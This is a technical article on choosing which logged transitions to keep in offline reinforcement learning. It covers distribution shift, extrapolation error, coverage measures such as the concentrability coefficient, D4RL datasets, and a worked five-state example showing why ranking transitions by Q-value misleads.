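# Choosing which data to keep in offline reinforcement learning when the behaviour policy and the optimal policy visit different states

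## Offline data, policies and the mismatch between them

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that derives a rule for making decisions from a fixed record of earlier decisions and their results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward, adjusts its behaviour and acts again. The offline form uses only the existing record, so it suits problems where new trials would be dangerous or expensive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), describes learning treatment decisions from patients' histories, sales dialogue from conversations with human staff, and new robot skills from the data for older ones.

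Logs used for offline reinforcement learning are often large and uneven, so practitioners may want to train on only part of a log to save computation or remove poor behaviour. A log records the states and actions of the behaviour policy that collected it, while the optimal policy would visit other states and act differently. A seemingly sensible rule for keeping data can therefore discard the few records needed to learn the optimal policy.

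### The decision process and the log

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the environment is in some *state* (for a patient, the symptoms and test results so far), a decision-maker takes an *action* (a treatment), and the environment produces a numerical *reward* and a next state. The probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

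A *transition* is one logged step, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of transitions in one episode, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Most work discounts the return by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 two steps away counts as 81. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected return from the states in which the task starts.

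The *Q-function* of a policy, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of its Q-values over the actions the policy would take there. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) explains it as the benefit of that action over the average performance expected from the state. A Q-value can be large because the state is good or because the action is good, and subtracting the state's value isolates the effect of the action.

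Q-values obey a recursion. For the optimal policy it reads

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a') \,\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A *Bellman backup* turns the equation into an update: it sets the estimate for $(s,a)$ to the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state. Learning algorithms repeat such backups over the logged transitions until the estimates settle, if they do.

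A policy also determines which states turn up when someone runs it, and how often. This is its *visitation distribution*. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the common discounted form,

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s),$$

in which states that the policy reaches late in an episode count for less. Multiplying by $\pi(a|s)$ gives the distribution over pairs of states and actions.

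The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the actions in the log. It may be one policy or a mixture, and *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained agents among the possibilities. Its action probabilities are often unknown. A hospital record shows which drug a physician chose but not how likely the same physician was to choose another, and several physicians may have treated the patients in one log. Some data collectors do not follow a policy in the formal sense, because their choices depend on more than the current state. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a maze controller that stores the waypoints it has already reached.

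When states repeat, one can estimate the behaviour policy by counting. Kim and Oh divide the number of times an action occurs in a state by the number of times the state occurs. With continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot, hardly any state occurs twice. An analyst must then fit a model of the behaviour policy, and the model's errors carry over into anything computed from it.

The log has its own state frequencies too. Levine and colleagues assume that they match the behaviour policy's visitation distribution. A real log can break that assumption, for instance when some episodes began in states where the task itself never starts. Writing $d^{D}$ for frequencies in the data, $\pi_\beta$ for the behaviour policy and a star for the optimal policy, the comparison that matters for data selection splits into two factors wherever the denominators are above zero:

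$$\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)} \;=\; \frac{d^{*}(s)}{d^{D}(s)} \times \frac{\pi^{*}(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}.$$

The left side is the *visitation ratio*. The first factor on the right compares how often the optimal policy reaches the state with how often the data contain it. The last factor is the *action ratio*, which compares the two policies' choices in that state. If a ratio has a positive numerator and a zero denominator, there is a gap in *coverage*, the extent to which the data contain what a given policy would visit.

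### Action shift and state shift

Any policy that improves on the behaviour policy must act differently from it, which can take it outside the logged data in two ways. One is *action shift*, in which the learned policy is in a state that the log contains but takes an action that the log doesn't contain for that state. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) points out that an action counts as unseen relative to a state. For example, a drug may appear thousands of times in a hospital log and still be an unseen action for patients with kidney failure, if no physician gave it to them.

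*State shift* occurs when the learned policy reaches states that are rare or absent in the logged data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives three causes. The policy may take an unseen action that leads to an unseen state. It may also reach one by chance, through an unusual starting state or an unlikely outcome of a familiar action. Finally, something outside the model, such as wind or a person in the way, may push the system off its usual course.

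Both shifts can occur even when the environment has not changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the mismatch between a learned policy's visitation and its training data to learning itself rather than to a change in the environment.

Levine and colleagues observe that state shift hurts the usual offline algorithms only when the finished policy runs, because training never evaluates the policy or the Q-function on states outside the log. Action shift hurts during training as well, because each backup uses the value of the action that the *learned* policy would take next.

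One remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, which limits both shifts, but the guarantee for states is weak. If the policies' action distributions differ by at most $\epsilon$ (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence), their state distributions differ by at most an amount of order $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The factor multiplying $\epsilon$ is 100 at a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. Levine and colleagues call the bound very loose in practice and add that every policy near a poor behaviour policy may also be poor.

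### How errors in unseen actions spread

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the training problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. For a logged transition from $s$ to $s'$, the backup uses the highest Q-value among all actions in $s'$, including actions that nobody took there. A neural network estimates the values of those actions from whatever similar data it has. Estimates that are too low do little harm, but taking the maximum favours those that are too high.

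Suppose the best logged action in $s'$ is truly worth 5, and the network assigns 25 to an unseen action that is worth nothing. With a discount of 0.9 the target for the earlier pair becomes its reward plus 22.5, where it should be its reward plus 4.5. A pair that *is* in the log, with a correct reward, now has a value 18 too high. If that pair is the best choice in its own state, the next backup passes an excess of 16.2 to the step before it. Fujimoto and colleagues write this as a recursion for the error $\varepsilon$ of a policy's Q-values:

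$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \text{local error}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[\varepsilon(s',a')\right].$$

The local error comes from the difference between the true transition probabilities and those in the data, with each possible outcome weighted by its estimated value. In the simplest setting, where a table holds one Q-value per state-action pair, Q-learning on a fixed log provably converges to the correct values of a different decision process. The transition probabilities in that process are the log's own frequencies, and an unseen pair ends the episode with a reward equal to its arbitrary initial Q-value.

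An online agent that overestimates an action's value tries the action, gets a lower return than it predicted and lowers its estimate. An offline agent can't correct the error this way because it learns only from a fixed log.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch on DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy network using a Q-network. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the first test, one DDPG agent collected a million steps while a second learned from the same data without acting. The second agent did much worse in every trial. In another test, the passive agent learned from a million steps collected by a trained expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. The estimates were also unstable when the agent learned from a large log that was deliberately noisy to give wide coverage.

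More data of the same kind may not help. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 result from Kumar and colleagues, in which an offline learner's performance on a simulated running robot first improved and then collapsed during training. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the collapse, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting. The mix of actions matters more than the amount of data. When the behaviour policy picks every action with equal probability, no action is out of distribution, and standard algorithms can do very well on the resulting data even though that policy performs badly.

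Most offline algorithms treat actions outside the data pessimistically, an approach that *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls conservatism. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of such actions, and TD3+BC adds a term that rewards copying the logged actions. These methods address action shift, but state shift can remain. Mao and colleagues plotted the states that trained policies reached on a simulated running task and found that CQL and TD3+BC tended to enter extremely low-value states outside the data.

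### Two kinds of learner, three operations on the data

*Behavioural cloning* treats the log as a supervised learning problem and fits a policy that gives the logged actions high probability. It ignores rewards. A *value-based learner* fits a Q-function by Bellman backups and derives its policy from that. In their plain forms, with a weight $w_i$ on each transition $i$, the two solve

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i|s_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{Q}\sum_i w_i\left(Q(s_i,a_i) - r_i - \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_i,a')\right)^2 .$$

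In practice, the value-based learner keeps the estimate inside the maximum fixed for several updates at a time, so that the target does not change with each one.

*Dropping* a transition means setting its weight to zero. For cloning, this only leaves the policy with one fewer example in that state. For a value-based learner, it can also affect the values of other states, because a kept transition may lead to a state from which no kept transition starts. The backup then has to guess that state's value without data on any action there, so it is no longer true that training never leaves the logged states.

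*Reweighting* keeps each transition but changes how much it counts. Levine and colleagues describe a family of methods that weight logged actions in proportion to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ controls how sharply the weights favour high Q-values. If two actions in the same state have Q-values that differ by $2\alpha$, their weights differ by a factor of about 7.4. Reweighting can correct for a state-action pair that is too rare, but not for one that is absent, because there is no example to weight. Fujimoto and colleagues give this as a reason why reweighting is not a general cure for extrapolation error.

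*Relabelling* replaces the logged action with a better one and requires someone who knows the better action. For a value-based learner, a relabelled transition is false unless a simulator supplies a new outcome, because the logged reward and next state followed from the old action. Cloning avoids this problem, but even perfect labels don't remove state shift. Levine and colleagues discuss a result from Ross and colleagues (2011) about a policy that learns from optimal labels at every logged state and errs there with probability $\epsilon$. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can carry the policy into unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. If the labelled states came from running the learned policy itself, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. With 100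 steps and an error rate of 1%, $H^2\epsilon$ is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, while $H\epsilon$ is one mistake per episode.

The two learners also benefit from different transitions. A bad action in the log harms a cloned policy, which copies it in proportion to its frequency. The same transition can help a value-based learner by giving the action a low value, so that the maximum does not select it. Cloning largely avoids distributional shift, but *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it often cannot surpass the behaviour policy. A value-based learner can, partly through *stitching*, which joins the good start of one trajectory to the good end of another when the two share a state.

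Neither cloning nor value-based learning performs best on every task. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms on 114 datasets. On Atari games, cloning on a filtered part of the data came first and cloning on all of it came second. On simulated locomotion tasks, the value-based method IQL had the highest average over the middle half of scores. Advice about which data to keep therefore has to be specific to the learning algorithm.

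### The D4RL benchmark

Researchers need shared logs to compare methods, and Omi and colleagues report that D4RL is still the most widely used source. Its best-known part is a set of locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where a robot such as Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d must run forward. Each robot has several logs, which differ in which policies collected them. The policies below were all trained with soft actor-critic, an online algorithm.

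| Set | Who collected the data | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | Every policy along the way, from the start of training to the medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Medium | One partly trained policy | 1 million |
| Medium-expert | Expert and partly trained policy, in equal parts | 2 million |
| Expert | One fully trained policy | about 1 million |

The dataset names don't specify an exact performance level or size. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the medium policy at about a third of expert performance, while *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) puts it at about half. Sizes vary by release, and the Hopper medium-replay set has 200,920 transitions in the original paper but 402,000 in the later version that the 2023 paper used. Returns within that later version also vary widely. Its 2,041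 trajectories have an average return of 467, but the best reaches 3,193, close to the expert set's average of 3,511.

The two mixed datasets, medium-replay and medium-expert, matter most for data selection because they contain both good and poor behaviour. When Fu and colleagues tested the algorithms of 2020, adding expert data to make up half of the medium-expert set improved results little over medium data alone, except on Hopper.

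D4RL reports a *normalised score*,

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}},$$

so that a uniformly random policy scores 0 and a reference expert 100. Scores from newer work need care. The original code no longer has active maintainers, and a library called Minari has partly replaced it with similar but not identical data. Omi and colleagues, who use Minari, also define the expert differently, as the average return of the dataset itself. On their scale, full marks on a medium log mean only that the learner matched a medium policy.

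### A small example

A task with five states can show most of the difficulties of data selection. The discount is 0.9, transitions and rewards are deterministic, and the task always starts at A. From A, the action *right* leads to B and *left* leads to X. From B, *go* leads to C and *stop* ends the episode with a reward of 0. From C, *go* ends the episode with a reward of 10, and from X, *go* ends it with a reward of 2. The fifth state, H, has a single action, *go*, which ends the episode with a reward of 12. H can't be reached from A, but it appears in the log because whoever collected the data started some episodes there.

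The log holds 100 transitions.

| State and action | Next state | Reward | Times in the log | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-go | end | 12 | 37 | 12 |
| C-go | end | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| B-go | C | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| A-right | B | 0 | 6 | 8.1 |
| X-go | end | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| A-left | X | 0 | 24 | 1.8 |
| B-stop | end | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Applying the recursion backwards from the end gives Q-values of 0.9 × 10 = 9 for B-go, 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for A-right and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for A-left.

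The transitions form 67 episodes, of which 37 start at H and last one step. The other 30 start at A: 24 go left and collect the reward of 2 at X, three go right and stop at B, and three go right and continue through B and C to the reward of 10. Estimated from these counts, the behaviour policy goes left at A with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and at B it chooses *go* and *stop* equally often.

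## Checking whether the data cover the optimal policy's path

Only 12 of the 100 transitions in the example log lie on the optimal policy's path from A through B to C. Filtering can remove some of those 12 but can't add more, so the first step in filtering a log is to check how well it covers the optimal policy's path.

### The concentrability coefficient

The usual measure of coverage is the *concentrability coefficient*. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it for a policy $\pi$ as the smallest number $C^{\pi}$ that satisfies

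$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)} \le C^{\pi} \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

For the optimal policy, the coefficient $C^{*}$ is the largest visitation ratio. It equals 1 when the data have the same mix of states and actions as the optimal policy, and it is infinite when the optimal policy visits a state-action pair that is missing from the data. If every pair makes up at least 1% of the data, $C^{*}$ is at most 100.

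In the example, the optimal policy spends a third of its steps on each of three pairs.

| Pair | Share under the optimal policy | Share in the log | State factor | Action ratio | Visitation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-right | 0.333 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 5 | 5.6 |
| B-go | 0.333 | 0.03 | 5.6 | 2 | 11.1 |
| C-go | 0.333 | 0.03 | 11.1 | 1 | 11.1 |

The coefficient is therefore 0.333/0.03, or about 11. Discounting the steps and rescaling their weights to sum to one changes the optimal shares to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, but the largest ratio is still 11.1. The shortfall has different causes at A and C. A appears in the log in nearly the right proportion, but the collectors usually went left there. C has only one action, so its whole shortfall comes from how rarely the collectors reached it.

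Older theory required much broader coverage. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, trace the coefficient to a 2003 paper by Munos, whose version is infinite if the data lack any state that some action can lead to. Many later versions take the worst case over all policies. In the example, a policy that goes right and then stops spends half its steps on B-stop, which gives a ratio of 0.5/0.03, or 16.7. Deleting the three B-stop transitions would make this all-policy coefficient infinite, although the optimal policy never uses them, and would lower $C^{*}$ slightly, to 10.8. Santos and colleagues add that the older coefficients are hard to act on because they depend on everything any policy could reach.

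### Why one covered policy is enough

A learner that acts on its estimates without adjusting for uncertainty needs broad coverage, because a rarely tried action can look best by luck. Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each other action gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a log has 490 tries of the best action and one try of each of ten others. There is a probability of $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%, that at least one of the ten gave a reward of 1 and so has a higher average than the best action.

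A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty that shrinks with the number of tries $n(a)$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat r(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2\,n(a)}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average reward, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. With 11 actions and $\delta = 1/500$, the penalty is 2.16 after one try and 0.10 after 490. The lucky action scores −1.16 and the best action 0.40.

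Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions. Let $\Gamma(s,a)$ be an upper limit on the error of one estimated backup, and let the learner subtract it at every backup. With high probability, the learned policy's estimated value is then no higher than its true value. Because the learner chooses the actions with the highest estimates, its policy is at least as good as the pessimistic estimate for the optimal policy. That estimate is too low only by the errors and penalties along the optimal policy's own path. Writing $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return from the start and $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy, they prove for episodes of $H$ steps that

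$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\left[\Gamma(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Pairs off the path don't appear in the sum. With a table of states and deterministic transitions, each term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the pair's count at that step. The example's counts of 6, 3 and 3 give 0.38 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.38. A thousand more visits to H would leave the sum unchanged, while nine more visits to each of B-go and C-go would reduce it to 0.93.

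Rashidinejad and colleagues express the guarantee through $C^{*}$. For $S$ states, $N$ transitions and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss of their pessimistic algorithm is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^{*}}{(1-\gamma)^{5}N}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Halving the loss takes four times as much data, and a log with twice the coefficient needs twice as many transitions for the same guarantee. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $\sqrt{S(C^{*}-1)/((1-\gamma)^{3}N)}$, so poor coverage has a real cost that a better algorithm can't remove. For $n$ episodes of fixed length $H$, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives the similar form $\sqrt{H^{4}SC^{*}/n}$.

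These formulas are too loose to certify a particular log. For the example at $\gamma = 0.9$ they give about 236, although no policy can lose more than 10 when rewards are at most 1. They are more useful for comparing possible cuts to the data. The quotient $C^{*}/N$ equals the largest ratio of optimal share to raw count. Deleting all 37 H transitions lowers $C^{*}$ from 11.1 to 7.0 and $N$ from 100 to 63, so the quotient stays at 0.111. Deleting one of the three C-go transitions raises the quotient to 0.167.

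Jin and colleagues let the data collectors choose actions in any way, without a fixed behaviour policy, provided that rewards and next states follow the environment's true probabilities. Filtering by state and action alone preserves this condition, but in a random environment, keeping transitions because they happened to give high rewards violates it.

### The true optimum and the best policy the data support

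Suppose the log had no C-go transitions. $C^{*}$ would be infinite, and no method could learn from the log about the reward of 10 at C. The best policy whose every step is in the log would go left, for a discounted return of 1.8, compared with 8.1 for the true optimum. A better learner could not close this gap of 6.3, because the log would lack the necessary data.

The guarantees adapt to this situation because the optimal policy is only one possible target. Rashidinejad and colleagues show for single decisions that the pessimistic learner competes with *any* covered policy, and they note that their other results also extend to such targets. Roughly,

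$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - \kappa\sqrt{C^{\pi}/N}$$

for every policy $\pi$, where $\kappa$ collects the remaining factors. The most useful guarantee comes from the policy with the best balance of return and coverage. A small gap need not ruin the comparison with the true optimum either, since the theory can charge separately for the fraction of the optimal policy's visits that the data miss. Without C-go, however, that fraction would be a third, and it would include the only reward on the path.

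Even the intact log may not contain enough data for a learner to choose the optimal policy. Suppose a learner subtracts $b/\sqrt{n}$ at each backup. Working back from the ends of the episodes, it estimates the value at A as $8.1 - 1.40b$ for going right and $1.8 - 0.39b$ for going left, so it goes right only if $b$ is below about 6.25. At $b = 7$ it goes left and earns 1.8, although the log contains every step of the better route. With ten times as many transitions in the same proportions, the threshold would rise to about 19.8.

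*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy, and not deploying a policy where coverage is poor. When some new trials are possible, *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Kushwaha and Dukkipati, 2026) proposes collecting them in the states where the value estimate is most uncertain.

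### When good coverage is not sufficient

The tabular bounds contain the number of states because they treat each state separately. With camera images or joint angles that number is enormous, so the learner must generalise through a class of functions such as neural networks. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) ask whether coverage of the optimal policy is then enough. They assume *realizability*, meaning that the class contains the true optimal Q-function, and *Bellman completeness*, meaning that the Bellman backup of any function in the class is also in the class.

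They prove that these conditions are insufficient. In one family of problems the coefficient stays below a constant and the class has only four functions, but coming within $\epsilon$ of the optimal return takes at least of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\min\left\{\sqrt{S},\; \frac{1}{\Delta^{2}}\right\}$$

transitions. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best action in any state. It can be arbitrarily small, and $S$ can be arbitrarily large.

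The basic hard instance has a coefficient of at most 2. At the start, one of the actions $u$ and $v$ gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$ and the other with probability $1/2 + \Delta$, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The action with the higher expected reward leads to a random member of a large group of states, all of which lead to a state $s_B$. The other action leads to a second large group and then to $s_A$. The collectors chose $u$ and $v$ equally often and always took action $z$ at the end, which gives a reward of 1 at $s_B$ and 0 at $s_A$. Of the unlogged actions at $s_A$, one also gives a reward of 1 and another gives $-2$, but the learner can't tell from the data which is which.

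Both groups of middle states therefore have the same optimal value, and the four candidate functions don't distinguish them. The learner can compare the payoffs of $u$ and $v$, which takes about 10,000 transitions when $\Delta = 0.01$. Or it can wait until the same middle state appears both as the result of a first action and as the start of another transition, which takes about $\sqrt{S}$ transitions. Until then it has to guess, with an average loss of just over 0.5.

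A single complete episode would solve this basic instance by showing where $u$ leads, which is a reason to keep episode identifiers when selecting data from a log. Liu and colleagues also construct a longer version that stays hard even when the data consist of whole trajectories. In that version, the number of trajectories needed grows with the smallest of $2^{H}$, $\sqrt{S}$ and $1/\Delta^{2}$.

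They also prove that several additional conditions make learning possible when the learner can estimate values accurately. One is a clear gap in value between the best action and the rest. Another, for continuous actions, is that value falls fast enough as actions move away from the best one. A third is a regularisation term that keeps the policy near a reference policy. With this term, the loss on the regularised objective falls in proportion to $\sqrt{C^{*}/N}$, with no factor for the number of states. A low coefficient is thus weaker evidence for a neural-network learner than for a tabular one, especially where the two best actions have nearly equal values.

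### Checks that do not need the behaviour policy

Computing $C^{*}$ requires the optimal policy's visitation distribution, which is unknown at this stage. Some methods estimate the visitation ratio from the data, but simpler checks can reveal many problems first.

The quickest check is to plot the return of every episode, but returns can make a log look better than it is if episodes aren't separated by starting state. The 67 episodes in the example have an average undiscounted return of 7.8 and a maximum of 12, but every return of 12 comes from an episode that started at H, and those that started at A average only 2.6. Returns can also make a log look worse than it is. If some episodes ended at B and others started there and continued through C, no episode from A would return 10, yet a value-based learner could stitch the episodes together.

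Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, summarise the upper part of the return distribution with its *positive-sided variance*:

$$\mathbb{V}_{+}[G] = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(G - \mathbb{E}[G],\,0\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $G$ is an episode's return. A high value means that some episodes did far better than average, so there is room to improve on the behaviour policy. Suppose a novice always scores 0, an expert always scores 1, and the expert supplies a fraction $p$ of the episodes. Only the expert's episodes exceed the mean, each by $1-p$, so the variance is $p(1-p)^{2}$. It peaks at $p = 1/3$, with a value of 0.148, and is zero for pure novice data and pure expert data alike. A value of 0.019 fits a mix with 2% expert episodes as well as one with 85%, so the measure needs the average return beside it.

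Starting states can distort this measure too. In the example, it is 5.5 for the 30 episodes from A and rises to 10.0 when all 67 episodes are included. H accounts for 98% of the 10.0, although the optimal policy has nothing to exploit there. Comparing each return with the average for its own starting state removes this effect.

*State coverage* is the number of different states or state-action pairs in the log, often with a measure of how evenly the data are spread over them, such as entropy. In experiments with two offline Q-learning algorithms, Santos and colleagues found that high-entropy data suited offline learning and that both variety and closeness to the optimal policy were desirable. Variety alone can't show whether the log contains the states the optimal policy visits. The example log has 79% of the maximum entropy for its seven pairs. Without C-go, it would have 81% of the maximum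 for the remaining six, so the data would appear slightly more evenly spread despite losing the only route to the reward of 10.

Exact counts don't work for continuous states. Jin and colleagues offer a substitute for problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$. They sum the outer products of the logged features into a matrix $\Lambda = I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$ and score each state-action pair by $\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$. The score is low where the log contains many similar vectors, and in the tabular case it reduces to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of times the pair appears in the log. An analyst can compute it along any proposed trajectory. The score depends on the features, though, and Steier warns that applying linear guarantees to arbitrary neural-network features can give false confidence.

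Another approach is to estimate the missing behaviour policy by behavioural cloning, then look for states where the clone rarely takes a promising action. Even with a perfect clone, this checks only the action ratio. It would miss C in the example, where the clone would take the optimal action with probability 1 but the visitation ratio is 11.

Mixtures of collectors cause further trouble. If collector $i$ follows policy $\mu_i$ and supplies a share $w_i$ of the episodes, Hong and colleagues show that the pooled data correspond to the policy

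$$\mu(a|s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_{\mu_i}(s)\,\mu_i(a|s)}{\sum_i w_i\,d_{\mu_i}(s)},$$

where $d_{\mu_i}(s)$ is how often collector $i$ visits the state. This is an average weighted towards whoever goes there most. It can describe none of the individuals: at B, a clone would go or stop with equal probability even if one collector always went and another always stopped. The average also loses the link between successive choices, so where different collectors' routes cross, the clone can start along one route and continue along another.

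With continuous actions, a clone trained on squared error can also get individual actions wrong. If half the drivers in a log steer at −1 to avoid an obstacle and half steer at +1, the action that minimises squared error is 0, which drives into the obstacle. A model that can represent several peaks avoids this error. Choosing the most frequent action in each state can also fail. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for any $C^{*}$ between 1 and 2, there is a one-step problem with several states where this rule loses at least $C^{*}-1$ for every sufficiently large log.

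The *Bellman–Wasserstein distance* aims to combine value and behaviour in one score. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, first fit the behaviour policy's Q-function by backups that use logged next actions instead of a maximum. They then draw a random action $a'$ in each sampled state and compare it with a logged action $a$ at the cost

$$c = Q^{\beta}(s,a') - \lVert a' - a\rVert^{2}.$$

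The distance is the lowest average cost of pairing random actions with logged ones, plus a smoothing term that lets two small neural networks estimate it. On D4RL's locomotion tasks, this estimate correlated better with the average score of seven offline learning algorithms than mean reward, mean Q-value or mean advantage did. Estimating it took about ten minutes on an older graphics card.

The distance is most clearly wrong on the mixed data that matter most for selection. On Hopper, the algorithms average 75.9 on medium-replay data and 62.2 on medium data, but the distance ranks the two datasets in the opposite order, with values of 238 and 306 respectively. Mean reward and mean Q-value also rank them in the wrong order. Mean advantage ranks them correctly, but the true average advantage of logged actions over the behaviour policy that produced them is zero by definition, so the small reported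 values mostly reflect estimation error.

The formula may explain the mistake. Hopper has three motors with commands between −1 and 1, so the squared distance between two valid commands can't exceed 12, while the scores on its datasets run from 22 to 391. Most of the score must therefore come from the Q-values, which measure how well the collectors did rather than how much a learner could improve on them. The method also draws its random actions only in logged states, so it can't detect missing states. In the example, the 37 H transitions alone have an average behaviour Q-value of 12, against 6.2 for the whole log, but they cover none of the optimal policy's path.

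## Why ranking transitions by a learned Q-function misleads

Fitting a Q-function to a log and keeping only the transitions with the highest Q-values can, in practice, produce a much worse subset than random selection. Q-values seem more informative than logged rewards because they account for what follows each transition, and a value-based learner can estimate them from pieces of different trajectories.

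In the example log, the ranking misleads even an analyst who knows the exact optimal Q-values. With a budget of 40 transitions, it selects the 37 H-go transitions, which have Q-values of 12, and then the three C-go transitions, which have Q-values of 10. The subset contains no transitions from A, where the task always starts, or from B. A policy cloned from it therefore has no data to guide its choice of action at A, or at B if it gets there.

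This ranking fails for three reasons even though every Q-value in it is correct. When the Q-function is learned, its errors are a fourth reason.

### High value without optimal visits

An optimal Q-value depends only on the rewards and transitions that follow a state and action. The states the optimal policy visits also depend on where the task starts. If the example task began at H instead of A, all seven Q-values would stay the same, but the optimal policy would visit only H rather than A, B and C. So no formula that uses only Q-values can recover the visitation distribution. H-go has the highest Q-value in the log, but the optimal policy never reaches it, while A-right has a Q-value of 8.1 and makes up a third of the optimal policy's steps.

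H is an extreme case because nothing leads there from A. The problem also arises among states that the optimal policy visits. When the reward comes at the end of an episode, discounting makes the Q-values rise along the path, from 8.1 to 9 to 10 in the example. With a discount of 0.99 and a single reward 100 steps after the start, the first Q-value is about 37% of the last. A strict cut keeps the ends of good episodes and drops their beginnings, so a clone learns what to do near the goal but not how to get there. Something similar is likely in D4RL's locomotion tasks, where episodes start almost at rest, because a robot that is already running well can expect more reward than one that still has to accelerate.

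### Differences between states outweigh differences between actions

A state's value cancels out when we compare the Q-values of two actions in that state, but not when we compare transitions from different states. H-go and A-right are each the best action in their state, so the difference of 3.9 between their Q-values comes entirely from the states' values.

In the example log, 87% of the variance in the exact Q-values lies between states and only 13% between actions in the same state. The imbalance can be far greater in large tasks. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives an average state value of about 15 for an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest, and an average gap of about 0.04 between its best and second-best actions. If the state values in a log were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, replacing the second-best action with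 the best one would move a transition in the middle of the ranking up by only 1.6 percentage points.

Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* that if one action in a state has a high value, the others are likely to have high values too. Ranking transitions by Q-value across all states can therefore keep mediocre actions from good states and drop the best actions from ordinary ones.

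### Top-ranked transitions resemble one another

The score of a transition doesn't depend on what the subset already contains. Once the subset has one H-go transition, the other 36 add no information for a tabular clone, but each still uses up a place. The top 40 in the example contain only two of the seven state-action pairs, whereas a random 40 would contain 6.3 on average. Similar states usually have similar values, so the top of a large log also tends to fill with near-copies.

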